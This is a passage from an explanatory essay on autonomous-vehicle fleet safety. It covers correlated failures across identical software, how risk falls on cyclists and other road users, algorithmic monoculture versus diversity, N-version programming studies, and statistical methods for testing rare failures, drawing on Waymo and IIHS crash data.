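With r = 1, the second option saves either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. This is the single choice with 100 times as many lives at stake, so if caution is reasonable in the single choice, it is reasonable here too. A designer who cares only about the average would still choose the second option, because the average is still 150. But Thoma's reason for following the average was that doing so is virtually certain to give a better result, which is no longer true when the correlation is strong.

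Correlation can also be an advantage if the choices come one after another. With r = 1, the center learns from a single attempt whether the second option works. If it does, the center keeps using it and saves 300 people. If it doesn't, the center switches to the safe first option for the remaining 99 accidents and saves 99 people. The average rises to about 200, and the worst result is only one life below the 100 saved by always using the first option.

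A fleet can't learn this way if all the failures happen on one evening, or if the harm is as hard to detect as the 20 extra cyclist deaths.

### When the same people bear the risk

Thoma's totals count all lives equally, regardless of whose they are. In *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu (2018) argues that coordinated vehicles could repeatedly shift burdens onto the same groups, even if nobody intends it. This can happen because a company copies its code to every car, or because learning algorithms with similar goals independently arrive at similar behavior. In both cases, individually defensible decisions add up to a policy that may be indefensible.

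Liu illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that minimizes harm will hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Suppose such a crash kills 60 percent of riders without helmets and 30 percent of riders with them. In 1,000 of these dilemmas, drivers who choose at random kill 450 riders, 150 of whom wear helmets. A fleet of harm-minimizing cars kills 300, all wearing helmets. That is 150 fewer deaths overall, but twice as many among the riders who took precautions.

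Liu doubts that anti-discrimination law would help the riders with helmets, because each decision has a justification and nobody intended the pattern.

However, uniform behavior doesn't by itself increase the total harm to a group. Suppose half of all human drivers pass cyclists at a distance that causes 1.0 deaths per 100 million passes, and the other half pass closer and cause 1.4. The average is 1.2, so 10 billion passes kill 120 cyclists, the same number as under the fleet's new rule. A regular cyclist meets so many drivers that the differences between them largely average out.

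Human driving can therefore be structurally unfair too. As with rolling stops, one company's rule is easier to change than the habits of millions of drivers. Liu concedes that discrimination may be easier to correct when it comes mainly from hand-written code.

This reply is weaker where some human drivers favor one group and some another, because their biases partly cancel out, while a biased rule favors the same group in every car. It is also weaker for learned behavior, which is harder to trace than a written rule. A company may also have little reason to correct a bias that favors its customers. Liu expects commercial interests to favor a car's occupants over pedestrians and other third parties.

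Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, is also concerned about wealth. He expects mostly richer people to own and use driverless cars at first, so systematically prioritizing occupants would shift risk onto poorer people in ordinary cars. This argument is less clear for robotaxis, whose riders pay only for a trip. Berkey thinks every company has a duty not to be the first to offer cars that prioritize their occupants, but that once one company does, others are probably permitted to follow. If so, a single company could release all the others from that duty, which is a reason for regulators to set a common rule.

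### What ethics bodies recommend and companies disclose

Official ethics bodies in Germany and the EU have stated principles but not numerical weights. The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Vehicles, which a government commission drew up in 2017, begins with two principles that Bonnefon and colleagues quote in their 2019 article. Under the first, the primary purpose of automated transport is to improve safety for all road users. Under the second, licensing is justifiable only if a system promises at least "a diminution in harm" compared with human driving. If human drivers would kill 200 cyclists and 100 occupants in the 10 billion passes, both of the fleet's lane positions would make both groups safer, so these two principles would allow either.

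An expert report for the European Commission on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles addresses the division of risk more directly. According to Krügel and Uhl, its fifth recommendation is that cars should adapt their behavior around vulnerable road users, and its sixth emphasizes the ethical implications of how cars continuously distribute risk. The fifth recommendation is a reason not to move toward the cyclist, but it doesn't settle how much extra risk an occupant should accept for the cyclist's safety.

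Koopman and Widen argue that a lower total risk is not enough and that companies must also limit the transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups. Whether the new lane position meets this condition depends on the baseline, because cyclists are safer than they would be with human drivers but less safe than they were before the update.

No maker appears to have published the weights its cars use. The closest public documents are patents, which Krügel and Uhl describe. In a method patented by Google and later Waymo, the car multiplies the probability of each bad event by its magnitude, adds up the results and compares its options. The calculation includes risks to pedestrians and other road users, but the patents don't specify who sets the magnitudes or how. Another Google patent, on lane position, describes a car moving away from a truck on one side even if this brings it closer to a small car on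 the other, but it also describes giving vulnerable road users more room. Companies patent many things they never use, so these documents don't show how Waymo's cars divide risk today.

Roff wants engineers to disclose how their systems trade one value against another. A system trained end to end may have no list of these trade-offs to disclose, because it learns passing distances from examples. A regulator could still ask a company how far its cars stay from cyclists, trucks and oncoming traffic, and use crash and near-miss data to estimate how those distances divide the risk among road users.

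## Would several different algorithms be safer than one?

If several companies' cars share the streets, a cyclist encounters several decision rules instead of one. Whether that is safer is a question about algorithmic monoculture. Most of the theory on this subject comes from work on hiring, where many employers may rank applicants with the same software.

### A more accurate algorithm, worse hires

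Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself, independently of its rival, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two people hired would be better on average if neither firm used it.

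Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models the paper covers, each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm's, each firm's ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the algorithm's.

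| | First hire | Second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms rank for themselves | 1.429 | 1.054 | 2.483 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 1.472 | 1.000 | 2.472 |

The algorithm improves the first hire but worsens the second. When both firms use the same ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up from a list that may be wrong, whereas with its own ranking it would judge the remaining candidates independently. Yet neither firm gains by being the only one to return to its own ranking. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm averages 1.236 points with it and 1.229 without.

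The loss in this example is under half a percent, and it exists only because two employers can't hire the same person. On the road, a car that brakes correctly for a cyclist doesn't stop the next car from doing the same. If an algorithm is more accurate in each car, the fleet has fewer failures on average, so the paradox doesn't apply to most driving decisions. It could apply where cars compete for something scarce, such as space on a side street that they all choose as the fastest detour.

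### The same people everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) consider the people an algorithm rejects. They argue that an arbitrary decision usually becomes a moral problem only when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, can shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities.

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, use the idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that controls access to later opportunities, to make a related case. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects and the more strictly it controls them. They borrow the example of a society in which only warriors have wealth and esteem, and one contest at age sixteen determines who becomes a warrior. Even if every child had the same training, a child with different talents would have no other way to succeed.

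In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that such worries are exaggerated. (Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 paper.) If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Even when all firms use the same algorithm, a candidate rejected by one may be hired by another, because the runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. With several algorithms, a candidate whom all of them rank second may get no job if each has a different favorite. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when a single ranking determines the outcome.

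This last point also applies to driving, since one recall removed Tesla's rolling stops. The argument about the number of jobs does not apply, because if every car fails to detect a man in an unusual wheelchair, no other pedestrian becomes safer. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their defense of a shared algorithm in hiring depends on the number of places being fixed. Their counterexample is film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more people.

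However, variety helps an excluded person less on the road than in hiring. An applicant needs only one firm to say yes, but a pedestrian needs every approaching car to detect them. Suppose one algorithm drives all the cars in a city and always misses the same 1 percent of people. If ten algorithms each drove a tenth of the cars instead, and each always missed a different 1 percent, then 10 percent of people would be missed, but each by only one car in ten. This spreads the burden more evenly, which partly answers Creel and Hellman, but the total number of misses is the same.

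### Agency, information and exploration

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture makes the system too easy to game, since everyone faces the same algorithm. They find that it can make gaming easier or harder, because with many algorithms an applicant can still pick one firm and game that firm's algorithm. The nearest equivalent on the road is an attacker who discovers how to fool a detector. The trick would work on every car if they all used one algorithm, but might work on only some if they used several.

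Hedden and Raghavan next point out that several employers who judge independently know more between them than any one of them does. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, different algorithms chose better people than one shared algorithm of the same accuracy. But a single ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, so in principle a monoculture can use the information its competitors would have. They doubt that this is always practical, because somebody still has to build all the component algorithms. For driving, the averaging would have to happen inside the car, because a Tesla and a Waymo that approach the same cyclist don't pool their estimates.

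The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns exploration. Suppose people choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, they drop it and never learn of their mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that when separate groups keep separate records, the groups identify the better option more often over a long enough period. If each group wrongly drops it 10 percent of the time, five groups with independent records all do so once in 100,000 times.

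In hiring, they reply, firms have to explore anyway, because only one of them can have the top candidate. The objection that a shared algorithm reduces exploration is stronger for driving, because nothing similar forces car companies to explore. All cars can make the same choice, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle or going around it. If all companies relied on the same sensors, for instance, nobody would learn from the road whether another combination works better. However, a single company can also experiment, in simulation or with part of its fleet. Hedden and Raghavan point out that Google and Netflix experiment in a similar way with their rankings.

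### Different software in different cars

Different companies can run different software in their cars, which changes how failures are distributed. One car can also run two different systems and compare them, which can prevent a failure.

In the example from the background section, a million cars meet an event 240 times a year, and there is a one in ten chance that their shared rule mishandles it every time. Suppose instead that four companies have 60 encounters each and use independent rules, each with the same chance of always mishandling the event.

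| Failures in a year | Chance with one rule | Chance with four rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 65.6% |
| 60 | 0% | 29.2% |
| 120 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 180 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 240 | 10% | 0.01% |

The average is 24 injuries a year with either one rule or four. With four rules, the whole population of cars is very unlikely to fail, but a year with some failures is more than three times as likely. This doesn't improve safety for collisions months apart, since four failures with 60 injuries each are as bad as one with 240. It does help with stalled cars, because twice as many stalls in one evening can do much more than twice the harm. During the San Francisco blackout, another company's cars, with a different rule for dark signals and a separate remote staff, might have kept moving.

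However, the four rules won't be fully independent. With 1,000 cars, a 1 percent failure rate and a correlation of 0.1 within each fleet, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 32 failures for one company and 16 for four independent companies. If the correlation between cars of different companies is 0.05, the standard deviation for four companies rises to 25, which eliminates most of the reduction.

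The average number of failures stays the same only if nobody repairs the flaws. Suppose each company repairs a flaw two weeks after its first failure. A single company then has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that causes about ten failures, one that reveals it and nine more before the repair, for an average of 1.0 failures. Four companies have an average of 0.4 flaws between them, and each flaw causes about 3.3 failures, for an average of 1.3. The average is higher because each company has to discover its own flaws. Sharing incident reports could prevent some of the extra failures, but a report helps another company only if its software has the same weakness.

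Real companies also differ in safety. If one has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles and another has 1.5, splitting the miles evenly between them gives a rate of 1.0, twice that of the safer company alone. But if only one company operated, nobody could compare the two to learn which was safer.

### Two programs that fail together

A second system inside the car could catch the first one's mistakes. The idea is older than automated driving. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them side by side and uses the majority answer. If each of two programs fails once in 1,000 cases, independently of the other, both fail on the same case once in a million.

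In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more, and Knight and Leveson compared its answers on these with those of a well-tested reference program.

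Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on only 0.23 percent of all tests, but it failed on 325 of the 936 tests that one program from Irvine failed.

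Some students had independently made the same mistake in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The student with the most real-time programming experience also had several faults in common with others.

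Knight and Leveson caution that their experiment covered only one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and that the result doesn't mean N-version programming is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work.

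### The Eckhardt–Lee formula

Programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate, because some situations are hard for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee expressed this mathematically. Let the difficulty d of a situation be the chance that a newly written program fails in it. The average of d over all situations is p, the failure rate of a typical program. In a situation of difficulty d, two independently written programs both fail with probability d × d. Averaged over all situations, this gives

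chance that both fail = average of d² = p² + variance of d

The chance that both programs fail is p² only if every situation is equally hard. Suppose each program fails 10 percent of the time in the hardest 1 percent of situations and never elsewhere. Then p is 0.001, and p² is one in a million. The actual chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as high. The second program can still catch 90 percent of the first one's failures, which would be a large improvement in a car but doesn't justify a claim of one failure in a million situations.

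Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods, which may find different situations hard. The variance is then replaced by a covariance, a measure of how far the two methods' difficulties rise and fall together:

chance that both fail = p₁ × p₂ + covariance of d₁ and d₂

If a camera system fails only in low sun and a lidar system only in heavy spray, the covariance of their failures is negative and the two never fail together. A van that hides a child from both sensors raises the covariance. A second system is therefore most useful if its designers choose it for different weaknesses, even if it is less accurate overall. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, another program that relied on the same lidar track would probably have repeated the mistake, but a check based on the side camera might have kept the car stopped.

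A second model trained on the same data may not differ enough from the first. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors that come from chance in the training process from errors that come from the data. Training again can reduce errors that come from chance. But if the data contain nobody from a rare group, every model trained on them may fail on that group, no matter how many models the company trains. If a group makes up 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the company needs a sample of about 46,000.

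### Do different suppliers make different mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. Twenty-three language models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common fault was again a shared mistake in geometry. Many programs drew a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that encloses them.

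Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the programs into every possible group of three and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of this benefit came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures. Without it, their average is about 173. No group of three failed more than 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Voting is evidently good at removing an error that only one program makes, but it can't remove one that two of the three share.

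Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that better models shared more mistakes in simulated stock trading. Seven language models responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each response that followed from the gap between the price and the true value, and compared what was left. These remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, and whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the variation in these remainders. Ross and colleagues also cite two studies of actual errors. In one, language models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. In the other, more capable models agreed on wrong answers more often.

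The trading result is weaker than it looks because seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. The remaining part of the responses was also not always error. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same happens outside finance.

Driving algorithms may be less similar to each other than language models are. Language models learn from largely overlapping text, while car companies keep their driving data private and use different sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, and Waymo combines them with lidar and radar. But the companies' cars meet the same kinds of people on the same kinds of road, and the pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested had the same trouble detecting children despite their different designs. Two companies' maps could also be wrong on the same day if a ramp closure is missing from the public record.

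The errors of different suppliers' systems therefore probably overlap less than those of two cars in one fleet, but more than they would if they were independent. None of these studies measures the overlap for commercial driving systems. Researchers could repeat Knight and Leveson's test by giving two companies' software the same recorded scenes, but a recording from one company's sensors won't suit the other company's software. Even a perfect test would take too long at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for the most reliable software.

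### What variety costs

Several versions of a program cost roughly several times as much as one, according to Shape of Code. Coding agents have made code cheaper to write, but each driving system still needs its own tests. If four companies split the traffic equally, each takes four times as long to gather a given number of miles as a single company with all the traffic would. Knight and Leveson expected engineers to duplicate only the most critical functions. In a car, these might be emergency braking and the decision to move off after a collision.

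Two systems in a car also need a rule for when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much, because the plane could land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. A car on a freeway has no equally safe default, since stopping in a lane is dangerous. If either system alone can trigger hard braking, the car misses fewer hazards but brakes for more false alarms. Two systems that each brake needlessly once in 10,000 miles, at different moments, would together do so once in 5,000 miles.

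If each company's fleet uses a different algorithm, traffic becomes less predictable. A cyclist who has learned how one company's cars behave at a junction can rely on it every day, but with five companies they have to recognize the make of each car and remember its habits. Police and firefighters would need five hotlines and five ways to move a stalled vehicle. Two cars with different rules for a four-way stop may misjudge each other, but two cars with identical rules will set off at once if they arrive at the same moment and both wait exactly two seconds.

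For problems of this kind, a company can vary the behavior of a single algorithm by adding randomness. Hedden and Raghavan mention this as a way for a monoculture to regain some of the benefits of variety. If each car in the line of Waymos near the Presidio had waited a random length of time, one of them would probably have pulled out early, as human drivers eventually did. Randomization works when several actions are acceptable and the trouble comes from every car choosing the same one. It would be a mistake for a decision such as whether to brake for a child, where one action is clearly better and every random departure from it adds risk.

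## Testing a driving rule whose failures are rare

The simplest way to test a driving rule is to drive a long way with it and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers. Their benchmark was the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

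If a fleet's true death rate is λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is exp(−λn). For a clean record to rule out the human rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that chance must be no more than 5 percent when λ equals the human rate:

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, assuming no deaths. With one death the fleet needs about 435 million miles, and with three about 711 million. A test with an 80 percent chance of showing that a fleet is 20 percent better than human drivers takes 11 billion miles. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

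Even a perfect result leaves a lot open. After 275 million clean miles, the highest rate the test can't exclude is still 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean about 109 deaths in the next 10 billion. More generally, after n clean miles,

deaths not excluded in the next m miles ≈ 3 × m / n

The million-car fleet from the background section drives 12 billion miles a year, so the number for that fleet is 131 deaths a year. The true figure may be close to zero, but we can't tell from the clean miles alone.

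The calculation also assumes that every mile is independent. Suppose instead that deaths come ten at a time, because a shared cause makes many cars fail together. At the human death rate, such an event happens once in about 900 million miles, so a fleet has a 74 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without one. To rule out that death rate, the fleet would need to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death.

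### Evidence from before the test

Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reproduces an email debate about the RAND figures. Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, thinks it silly to assume only 100 cars. A hundred thousand cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, the distance Kalra and Paddock give for measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent. Lorenzo Strigini, of City St George's, University of London, replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a vehicle should be allowed into mass use. A fleet of 100,000 cars could cover the miles, but it would expose the public to the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

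Strigini compares this with airliners. Most large types turn out to have low accident rates, but a regulator must decide beforehand whether a new type will be one of them or one of the few that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design. That decision depends heavily on how much confidence people can justify before the first flight.

Suppose a new driving system causes either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles, and engineers have good reason to think the two rates equally likely. After 50 million miles without a death, the probability that the system has the lower rate is 90 percent. If the engineers had initially given the lower rate a probability of only 10 percent, the same record would raise it to 51 percent.

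Engineers can gain some of that early confidence from evidence about the system's parts. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that moves between fast and slow driving, and between intersections and the roads that connect them. Hazards that require braking appear at random, and the software detects each one in time, late or not at all. Using rates from recorded traffic and from tests of the perception software, the model gives the probability of an accident over a set number of hours. The model covers only the hazards that its builders thought to include.

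### Old miles and new software

All of this assumes that the fleet keeps the same decision rule. If a company changes its software every six weeks, each version drives about 23 million miles at Waymo's pace of about 50 million miles a quarter. If nobody dies in that time, the version's record alone can't rule out a death rate as high as 13 per 100 million miles, twelve times the human rate.

Chambers, a systems engineer, holds that changing one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates any claim based on past safe operation. This is the strictest view, and it goes too far, since most of the software usually stays the same. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, agree that updates can break the assumption of a constant failure rate, but think the assumption can still be a useful approximation.

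Waymo's results support the milder view, at least for averages. In a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists. The figures for 271.3 million miles, given in the background section, are within four percentage points of these, even though nearly four-fifths of those miles were not in the paper and Waymo had changed its software many times.

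But the August 2025 update that made cars drive past stopped school buses was one of those changes. So although past miles are decent evidence about a new version's overall crash rate, they are poor evidence about whether it contains a new error of some particular kind.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. The latest edition covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through the end of June 2026.

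| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, when human drivers would have had 58.

The crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA regardless of fault. The human crash rates come from police records in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It can't yet adjust for the time of day.

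Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Uncertainty about unreported crashes therefore affects the size of the reduction but could not account for all of it. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

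The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. The total includes cases in which a human driver hit the Waymo, so it doesn't show that the software was to blame, but these crashes are worth checking for a pattern, such as braking that drivers behind don't expect.

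### Independent checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people normally report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs reports in *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* that the rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

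For single cities, the results depend more on the method. In San Francisco, IIHS found a crash rate 35 percent lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different crashes and years, but the gap is wide enough to make any single-city figure uncertain. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

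To make the crashes comparable, the researchers judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported, and kept only 22 percent of 736 crashes from several companies. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that this leaves very few crashes to compare with human drivers' millions. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so the imbalance itself does no harm. Waymo had 64 crashes in driverless operation, so its true rate is very probably between 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, far below 4.06. The objection is much stronger for a rare kind of crash, which may happen once or not at all in 50 million miles.

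Differences in the streets also complicate the comparison. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Crashes on slow streets are less severe whoever is driving. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did, which may be because robotaxis do more of their driving at night.

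The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which worked with Waymo, partly answers the objection by comparing Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models as well as with all vehicles. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than the recent models. This comparison removes much of the advantage of a new car, but the human drivers could still be drunk.

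IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its study depends on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Other companies don't have to publish comparable mileage, so nobody can repeat the study on their vehicles.

### Deaths, and errors that the average hides

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none over that distance, the total would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and it would combine miles driven by many versions of the software. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and for that combined count the drop from 58 crashes to three is good evidence. Cars that cause fewer serious injuries probably cause fewer deaths too, unless some rare failure is unusually deadly.

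A low average injury rate can hide rare failures. Suppose one error in the shared rule injures someone once every 100 million miles. It would add 0.01 to Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, far less than the random variation of about 0.1 either way. In the million-car fleet, the same error would injure 120 people a year, all in the same way.

Waymo's comparison omits many of the errors described in the previous sections. It includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it leaves out cases where a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, blocks an ambulance, or makes two other drivers swerve into each other. It also excludes freeways, so it would have left out a collision in a closed freeway lane.

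The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* includes both kinds of evidence. It covers the recall over flooded roads and mentions a 2025 recall of 1,212 cars after a series of minor crashes with obstacles in the road. It also reports Waymo's claim that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That claim can be true even if the cars had these defects.

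### Testing chosen situations

Engineers can stage rare situations instead of waiting for them. In scenario testing, they choose situations that seem dangerous and run the software through them on a closed track or in simulation. Waymo compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard, a stricter standard than the average driver. The test with seven school buses in an Austin parking lot was also a scenario test.

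Zhao and colleagues compare scenario tests with random driving and find that neither is always better. Suppose a company can run 10,000 tests and divides them equally among 100 kinds of situation. One kind makes up 1 in 10,000 of the situations on real roads, and the software fails in 5 percent of them. Using all 10,000 tests for random driving would give a 5 percent chance of exposing the flaw, while 100 tests of that one kind give a 99 percent chance.

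Now suppose the flaw affects a common situation that makes up a fifth of all driving, and the software fails in one of every 1,000 such cases. Random driving includes 2,000 of these cases and finds the flaw 86 percent of the time. The 100 scenario tests find it only 10 percent of the time, because most of the scenario testing covers situations in which nothing is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against judging safety by the number of bugs found. In a study of large IBM systems, more than 60 percent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Removing many of these may improve safety less than removing a few that cause a failure every five years. This is good advice for deciding which bugs to fix first, but in a fleet of a million cars, a single 5,000-year bug would cause about 200 failures a year.

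Scenario tests can reveal errors that the whole fleet would repeat, because a car that fails the same test again and again will presumably fail on the road too, as will its copies. They can also show whether failures are concentrated on particular groups, if the testers replace the adult in a scenario with a child or a wheelchair user. They don't measure how often failures would occur on the road, and a perfect score on every listed scenario leaves the risk in the unlisted ones unknown.

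### Simulation with rare events drawn more often

To get a rate from chosen situations, engineers can make rare events common in simulation and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each simulated failure counts with a weight:

weight = real probability of the situation / simulated probability

Suppose a child runs out from behind a van once in 100,000 trips. Engineers simulate 1,000 trips and put the child into half of them, so each trip with the child has a weight of 1/50,000. If the car hits the child in 25 trips, the estimated rate is 25 × (1/50,000) / 1,000, or one collision in 2 million trips. If the child appeared at the natural frequency, they would need to simulate 2 million trips on average to see one collision. Zhao and colleagues cite studies that have used the method for cars changing lanes and for cars following one another.

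The method can therefore show how often the rule fails and, if the simulation contains the right people and places, whether the failures repeat and where they concentrate. But the results depend on how accurate the engineers' estimates of real-world probabilities are. If children run out ten times as often as the engineers believe, there will be ten times as many of these collisions as estimated.

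The simulator may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues propose checking it against real driving, and give an invented example. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations, a rate of 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25 percent. They want to be 95 percent confident that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data give only 83 percent confidence. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91 percent, and the simulator passes only after they improve it.

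They then run 50,000 simulations and conclude that the real rate lies between 0.7 and 5.0 percent. The 500 real situations alone gave a range of about 1.8 to 5.0 percent. The simulations added almost nothing because the allowance for the simulator's error was so large. Near misses are also fairly common. Deaths are much rarer, so a margin of two percentage points would be useless for estimating their rate.

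Waymo has also used simulation to study deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver, who had to respond. This is direct evidence about crashes that people cause, but the reconstructions can't include a crash that only driving software would cause, such as the dragging in San Francisco in 2023.

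### Running new software silently

A car can also run two versions of the driving software at once. The old version drives while the new one receives the same sensor data and plans what it would do, without controlling anything. The company records the moments when the two disagree. This test puts nobody at extra risk from the new software, and a large fleet can cover millions of miles in a few days and encounter situations nobody had listed.

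Its main limit is that other road users react to the old version. If the new one would have braked for a cyclist, nobody learns whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. Errors that both versions share also produce no disagreement, so the test would not reveal that the new version had inherited a failure to recognize an unusual wheelchair.

Engineers can make much the same comparison using past failures. For example, in the analysis of nine low-visibility Tesla crashes, the improved software would have affected only three.

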